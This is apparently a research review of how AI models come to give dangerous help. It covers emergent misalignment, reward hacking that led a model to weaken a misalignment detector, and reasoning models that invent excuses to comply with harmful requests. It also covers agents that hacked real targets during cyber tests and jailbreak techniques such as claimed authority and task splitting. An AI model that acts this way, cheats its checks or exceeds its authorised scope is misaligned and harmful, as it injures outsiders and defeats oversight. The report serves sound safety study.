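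The shift in dangerous content shows that emergent misalignment can weaken protection against harmful requests. It was 0.64 in Ministral-3-14B, the worst-affected model, but that model's overall refusal rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points. One possible reason is that a model can respond to a dangerous question safely without refusing it, and the training may have made some of those safe responses harmful. The refusal rate also covers all eight behaviours, including tests where a refusal would be unusual, so refusals of dangerous requests could have fallen by more.

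A misaligned model may also be an unreliable source of dangerous information. When misaligned, Ministral-3-14B scored 6.7 percentage points lower on tests of general ability, made up facts much more often and gave more incoherent answers. Someone who got weapons instructions from it would have good reason to doubt them. Domingues and colleagues measured whether answers were hazardous, which doesn't establish that they would have worked.

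Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reached a similar conclusion with one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B. They reproduced emergent misalignment by training the model on risky financial advice, but found no strong effect on its responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character, one of many the model can play. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to slip a security flaw into a beginner's program, so each training example pushes the model slightly towards malice. Evans points out that the model could learn the task by being malicious only about code. But none of the examples show it behaving well elsewhere, so nothing in the training limits the change to programming.

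Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular theme.

1. They compared each feature's activity before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, out of 2.1 million.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it misaligned.
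3. They weakened the most effective features in the misaligned models to see whether the bad behaviour went away.

Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest responded to toxic speech from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Changing the features changed the behaviour, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

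*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Evans's team also saw the effect in base models, which have not had safety training, and OpenAI saw it in the helpful-only model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training strengthened features related to deception and jailbreak personas in four open-weight models, and suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adjusting single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

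The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. "DAN", the persona in a well-known jailbreak, appeared in the chains of thought of some of OpenAI's misaligned reasoning models. Emergent misalignment and role-play jailbreaks may therefore draw on some of the same internal features, even though they lead to different behaviour.

### How easily can developers reverse it?

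A small amount of retraining seemed to reverse the effect in GPT-4o. In Wang and colleagues' tests, about 120 examples of secure code cut the model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The health advice worked even though the misalignment had come from training on code.

Rao and colleagues at first found an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B. Forty examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, and training it on more bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. This is a good reason to check what else a model learned from the retraining data besides good behaviour, though it doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different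 model and different data.

A model can also pass the usual tests while remaining misaligned in particular situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Evans's team, a model learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when that trigger was present.

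Developers may get better warning of misalignment by checking the model's internal features. In OpenAI's tests, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% to 75% of the data, depending on the subject.

### Misalignment from cheating in training

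Few developers would deliberately train a product on bad advice, but models can learn to cheat during ordinary training. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a training task without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by fooling the program that checks its code.

Anthropic studied this in November 2025 with an experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also cooperated with malicious actors, although nobody had trained it to.

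That cooperation comes closer to dangerous help than hostile remarks in a chat do. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming, which is where an AI agent is most likely to have the tools to do damage.

OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the main test of general misalignment. The two companies used different models and tests, so it is hard to say to what extent reward hacking usually leads to other misbehaviour.

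The remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but stayed close to its normal level if they had been told this. The result resembles Betley's control experiment, where training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment if the user had asked for insecure code. In both cases, the model seems to generalise from what the behaviour implies about the assistant's character.

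### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment has appeared in too many models and datasets to be a fluke, but its reported size is less reliable. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual data, which produced misalignment rates of 5.9% for unpopular tastes in art and design and 4.5% for toilet-themed text. These rates are close to the 5.9% that Betley's team reported for insecure code on the larger set of questions, though the models and judges differed. Some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore be a general disturbance caused by odd training data.

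The original insecure-code dataset doesn't work on every model either. When Domingues and colleagues trained their eight models on it, the average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight main questions was 0.00. Their newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed after training on any of the 13 datasets. They caution that their fine-tuning method altered only part of that model's unusual architecture, so the result does not prove that newer models are immune.

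Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause emergent misalignment through a company's fine-tuning service, using data that looks merely inaccurate. Such data might get past a filter for malicious training examples. But anyone who wants weapons help would do better to train the model to comply with harmful requests, as testers have done with both open-weight and closed models. Emergent misalignment would suit someone who wanted to sabotage a model that other people rely on.

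### Reasoning models that talk themselves out of refusing

Harmless training can weaken refusals more directly. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it refuse less often, apparently because the new training overwrites some of the old. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a different failure, in which reasoning models given extra training in mathematics or programming still recognise that a request is harmful but then find an excuse to answer it.

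In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had said nothing of the kind, and it helped. In other cases, the model assumed that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story. Attackers use the same excuses in jailbreaks, but here the model came up with them itself.

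Yong and Bach gave 313 harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models complied with 60 to 95% of the requests, without any disguise or persuasion from the user, whereas the models they were trained from had complied with fewer than 5%. The researchers then used GPT-5 to check the models' written reasoning for self-jailbreaking, which it found in 20 to 60% of the harmful responses. GPT-5's labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 examples. Self-jailbreaking therefore explains only part of the drop in refusals.

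The models could still distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95 to 99% correctly.

To test whether the excuses caused the compliance, the researchers examined one model's internal signals for compliance and for how harmful the request seemed. They paused the model after it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. On their scale, an excuse raised the compliance signal by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness signal by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed each signal by 0.2 or less. The model also refused more often when the researchers artificially restored the harmfulness signal after an excuse.

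To remedy this, Yong and Bach retrained one model with as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety added to its original 1,000 reasoning examples. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was just as good at science and mathematics. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model no longer acted on it.

This helps to explain why longer reasoning made OpenAI's early reasoning models harder to jailbreak but made the models discussed here less safe. A model can use the extra reasoning to notice a trick or to invent an excuse for complying. Which it does probably depends on whether its developer included safety in the reasoning training. The danger is greatest when a small team improves an open model's mathematical ability and publishes the model without checking whether it still refuses harmful requests.

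Self-jailbreaking has clearly released harmful help without an attack, but there is less evidence that it has released dangerous capability. The test requests covered hate speech, ordinary crimes and illegal goods, and the judge rated how harmful each answer was, with a threshold of only 2 on a 1-to-5 scale. The models were also small, so they probably had less expertise that could be hazardous. A large reasoning model with the same fault could do more damage, though a separate classifier could still block its answers if the developer hosted the model.

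### Agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

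The agents were trying to score well on the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they developed a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, although each was supposed to work separately. The incident looks like reward hacking, except that the cheating involved an attack on a real company.

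Later that month, agents also attacked outsiders during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges. According to the institute's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The Record reports that one agent planted malicious code in a real software project, created fake online identities and sent phishing emails to developers. The developer who received the code rejected it, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

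Anthropic found four more incidents in tests that an outside partner had built. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. An agent in that position might reasonably treat a real company's computer as part of the exercise.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. AISI urged readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", The Record reported. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely.

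### Which safeguards were switched off?

According to Axios, AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work during its test, and it did not tell the agents to stay off the internet. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude also ran without the cyber safeguards in the company's released models. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, so OpenAI's agents may well also have had fewer safeguards than its public products.

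AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they can do, including whether someone could misuse them for cyberattacks (*Incident Report*, 2026). If a classifier blocked every attempt to write an exploit, the test would measure the classifier rather than the model's ability to write one.

The testers had already removed the safeguards and asked for hacking, so the agents did not release their hacking skills by themselves. But nobody had planned the agents' choice of target. The incidents are good evidence that an agent given permission to use certain skills can turn them on people who never agreed to it. We can infer little from these incidents about how often a public product would do the same with its classifiers on.

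Some of the test's conditions could also occur in real use, however. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use, lacks the classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI says its test did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, but an invited organisation that connected the model to the internet and gave it a difficult security task would recreate at least two of the test's conditions.

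### Why filters for human requests may miss this

Most safeguards against misuse are designed to detect people who want something harmful, but in these incidents the person had asked for something legitimate. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports AISI's view that harm can also come from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope".

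The content of an agent's work may not reveal the problem either, because an exploit written for a practice machine can look the same as one for a company's server. Other steps in an attack, such as opening an account or submitting code to a software project, are routine. To judge these steps, a monitor needs information about what the user authorised and whether the target belongs to someone else.

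Account reviews and vetting also work less well here, because an honest user can set off an attack by accident. Banning that user would stop the activity but leave its cause in the model. Monitoring one conversation at a time is also less effective when many agents work together, because each record may contain only a small part of the plan.

Classifiers would still catch some of this conduct. One that blocks all exploit development would do so whether the idea came from the user or the agent. But vetted security teams need to develop exploits, so their version of a model has to allow it, and their agents are the most likely to have powerful tools.

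Limiting what an agent can reach suits this problem better than limiting what it can write. If an agent can connect only to the test network, it can't attack a stranger's computer, even if it tries. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network access. Its security team noticed the July incident through unusual data transfers out of its systems, after some agents had already acted. AISI then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

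### How strong is the evidence for each route?

| Behaviour | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it releases dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Strong, in many deliberately altered models, though its size is uncertain | Weak for weapons, moderate for other dangerous content |
| Self-jailbreaking | Strong in small open-weight reasoning models | Moderate: the models gave harmful help, but nobody tested whether it amounted to expert help |
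| Agents exceeding their task | Strong, from several incidents with leading models | Strong for cyberattacks with safeguards reduced, weak for ordinary products |

For someone seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon, a jailbreak or an altered open-weight model is still much more reliable than any of these behaviours. Emergent misalignment barely affected CBRN answers in most of the models tested, and a small amount of safety training greatly reduced self-jailbreaking in the model where researchers tried it.

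Cybersecurity is different because an agent can carry out an attack itself, so no person has to understand and follow its instructions. The agent incidents also involved some of the most capable models available, whereas most of the other evidence comes from small or older models. Even if a developer stopped every jailbreak, it would still have to prevent an agent from using its permitted skills on the wrong target.

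## Have jailbreaks led to harm outside tests?

Attackers have used AI models to break into real organisations and steal data. In at least one large campaign, they got past the safeguards by lying about what the work was for. In the documented biology cases, people asked for help and some got it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models people misused, because outsiders can't read the conversations.

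### An espionage campaign that misled Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the company's account, the attackers convinced Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They breached a small number of them, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

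This was a jailbreak, and a simple one that relied on claimed authority.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source for this account. Without the company's records, outsiders can't check what share of the work Claude did. The figure is also hard to interpret, since the 10 to 20% left to people may have included the most important decisions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story because the story advertised the model's ability and the company's vigilance.

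### Break-ins in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which had already done damage.

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it went unnoticed.
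- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and extracted students' personal data from an education company.
- A single French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

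It is less clear how much of this depended on jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't describe any specific trick that the Russian group or the ShinyHunters affiliates used to get past Claude's refusals. Many of the tasks, such as organising files or exporting a database, are routine when the person asking owns the data. The activist and some ShinyHunters affiliates also used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made their traffic look legitimate and account monitoring less likely to catch them.

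Outsiders can check more of this account than of the 2025 one. Anthropic published technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for, and in July Microsoft had described how the Russian group attacked hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic did not name most of the victims, so their losses are hard to confirm.

We also don't know what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators. That is plausible for the lone activist but less obvious for ShinyHunters, whose affiliates belonged to an established criminal business. AI probably did make them faster. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

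### Safeguards that worked only in part

Some attackers found that Claude refused a whole task but would help with its parts. An Iranian operator building surveillance malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small pieces across several sessions. Researchers had already studied this split-task attack in tests, and here it helped produce working surveillance tools. Anthropic saw the operator use Claude to build and test the tools, but not to run live attacks.

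A group in northern Yemen used similar methods to develop guidance software for rockets. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* infers from the context that the group was the Houthi militia. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

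Another group's main goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It never got access, but it stole keys for several providers' AI models from one AI vendor and used them for further attacks. It also attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

### Five cases of concerning biology

Anthropic's September account also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm. All had got around its ban on use from certain countries, some through resellers.

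| Research | What the safeguards did | Was there a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Blocked help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research papers | Not for the blocked requests; the later papers described the work in milder terms |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models | No |
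| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Allowed Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application | No; the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Allowed most of the work | No |
| Redesigning toxins | Allowed most of the work | No, though the researcher had Claude keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

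In the last three cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons of mass harm, and much of the research in these cases could equally lead to medicines. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

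The chikungunya case is more worrying for people who rely on blocking. The scientists used a platform that served dozens of researchers, and its developer programmed it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means other biologists can't judge whether the research was as concerning as the company thought. Anthropic does not present the cases as a sign that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

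### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and weapons

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

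It is unclear how many of these users needed a jailbreak. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, mentions that users can bypass refusals. But the reported pressure to refuse less suggests that some users may have got answers just by asking.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) raises the question of whether it should have. Without an investigation, nobody can tell whether each user was curious, writing fiction or intending to hurt someone. The employees judged that a student could follow the guides, but that doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

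### What lies between an answer and an injury?

Someone who gets a correct answer from a jailbroken AI still needs materials, skill and time to do harm, and has to avoid being caught. These obstacles are small in cybercrime. An attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and the AI can do the skilled work. One of the 2026 break-ins went from first access to bulk theft in hours. The attacker may also live in a country that won't arrest them.

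Making a pathogen requires physical supplies, and companies that make DNA to order may screen what customers request. A determined expert can still make considerable progress. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a deadly pathogen, then put the unassembled components in test tubes for a colleague to take to a White House meeting. Esvelt already knew the field, so this is weak evidence about what novices could do. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at evading DNA screening in tests, which gives some reason to think screening is becoming less of an obstacle.

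Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find difficult to write down, is the hardest obstacle to measure. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

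Even if they are right, several weeks of practice gives other people time to notice. A person working alone has to explain the equipment and deliveries, and a failed first attempt means more orders and delay.

### What happens when novices use AI in a laboratory?

The largest laboratory trial suggests that turning written guidance into laboratory work was still difficult in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring what people could do after a successful jailbreak. Over eight weeks, participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its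 genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

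So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

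The result was surprising because the same generation of models did extremely well on written tests. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). A novice using such a model may still not know which question to ask or when an answer is wrong.

Bad advice explains part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The lower rate had made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main problem.

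The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the rest. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much a jailbroken model could help a novice now.

### Trials on computers and on paper

AI helps more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested two groups of novices, one of 10 people and one of 47, on eight sets of biology tasks that involved no lab work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

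The largest study of attack planning found that an unnamed pre-release AI model gave little benefit in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used the model and others used only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones.

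Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon, where the study's lead researchers work, then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested. The grades were expert guesses, since nobody carried out a plan. Because the standard was strict, the model may still have provided a smaller benefit in biology, where the finding was "no material uplift".

In the newest trial, in November 2026, the AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material help, but also reports that the results were not statistically significant and included an extreme outlier. The trial was too small to settle much, and its results can't rule out a benefit. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

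All these trials studied people with little or no training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had far more training than that. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for trials of expert users, and for new trials every six months because models change quickly.

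### Why is so little biological harm known?

On one reading, the safeguards and practical obstacles work. Anthropic's classifiers stopped the chikungunya application and limited the bird flu researcher to weak models. Most novices in the laboratory trial failed even with models that had no classifiers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter classifiers or restricted access, although attackers were active on its other models.

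On the other reading, it is too early to tell. Biological attacks were rare before AI, so a few years without one are weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. If one serious attack happened every ten years on average and AI tripled the rate, the chance of seeing none in a given year would still be 74% (*e*<sup>−0.3</sup>), compared with 90% at the old rate. It would take about ten years without an attack to make the higher rate look unlikely.

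Misuse is also hard to see. Anthropic believes that no company had published evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform before September 2026, and nobody monitors models run on private computers. The models are also new, and an attacker who started work with a 2026 model might need months or years to cause harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey that measured expert concern rather than harm. In it, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

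A new laboratory trial could help separate these explanations. It would give one group the internet alone, a second group a 2026 model with its normal safeguards, and a third the same model without them. If only the third group did much better, the safeguards would be blocking substantial help from the model. If no group did much better than the others, practical obstacles would be the likelier explanation. If both AI groups did much better, the lack of known attacks would more likely reflect luck, a shortage of people who want to carry them out, or a failure to detect them.

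A trial can't measure what real users intend or do with an answer, but following up on actual cases would help. If companies reported the most serious requests to the authorities, investigators could learn whether the people who got an answer lost interest, tried and failed, or never meant to act.

Anyone has been able to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro with almost no effort since at least May 2026. If safeguards are the main obstacle to misuse, attempts should become more common as such poorly protected models improve and spread. If investigators look for attempts for years and still find almost none, a lack of materials, skill or motive probably matters more than safeguards.

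## How should the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

In June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. They had no agreed scale for judging its severity. Anthropic and other companies have since begun to write one, and the Fable 5 case is a good test of it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less guarded version, Mythos 5, on June 9. The company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

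Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. The White House then heard of it almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to officials during a call about something else, and they urged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that the cyber skills of every company's frontier models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

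Accounts of June 12 differ. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down, and was given no details of the threat.

The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

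On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a fragile truce.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, appears to be the only outside expert who read the Amazon report during the suspension. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion.

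Her account is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code. Through several manual steps, they turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

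Anthropic says one of the results was code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That code could also be a test script, because a script can test a repair by attempting the attack the repair is meant to stop. Moussouris also acknowledged that somebody could turn the test scripts into exploit demonstrations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

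The finding is hard to classify because the work spans Anthropic's categories of cyber use, from benign repairs to high-risk exploits. A model also has to find a flaw before fixing it, so a safeguard that allows repairs but blocks searches for flaws will be hard to enforce.

### Why officials and Anthropic disagreed

Officials feared that the jailbreak gave the public access to parts of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have been imposed if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

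Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government had offered only verbal evidence. Testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

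Moussouris thought the report was a poor basis for export controls. In her view, the researchers had asked for exactly the help that defenders need from AI every day, and Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to give that help without making it worse at defence. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report when they signed an open letter, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the jailbreak could do.

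Anthropic has the stronger case about what the researchers demonstrated, but it is less clear what else their technique could have made Fable 5 do. They tested it on known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find, so the results don't show whether it would have let Fable 5 find the difficult flaws that only Mythos 5 could. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on hard, unfamiliar code and compare Fable 5's results with Mythos 5's. The published accounts don't describe such a test.

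The absence of a universal jailbreak also gave only limited reassurance. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Officials therefore had some reason to worry about skilled attackers, but the Amazon report was weak support for a measure that also took the models away from defenders worldwide.

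### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding more often, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any repair would weaken the model for defenders.

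The US government's CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". That would support Anthropic's claim that the original bypass was minor, but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's judgement.

Since Anthropic relaxed its rules in September, users of Fable 5.1 can openly get much of what the Amazon researchers needed a workaround to get.

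### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. The draft draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been used to score software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades.

A severity scale is useful because developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments when to step in.

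The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

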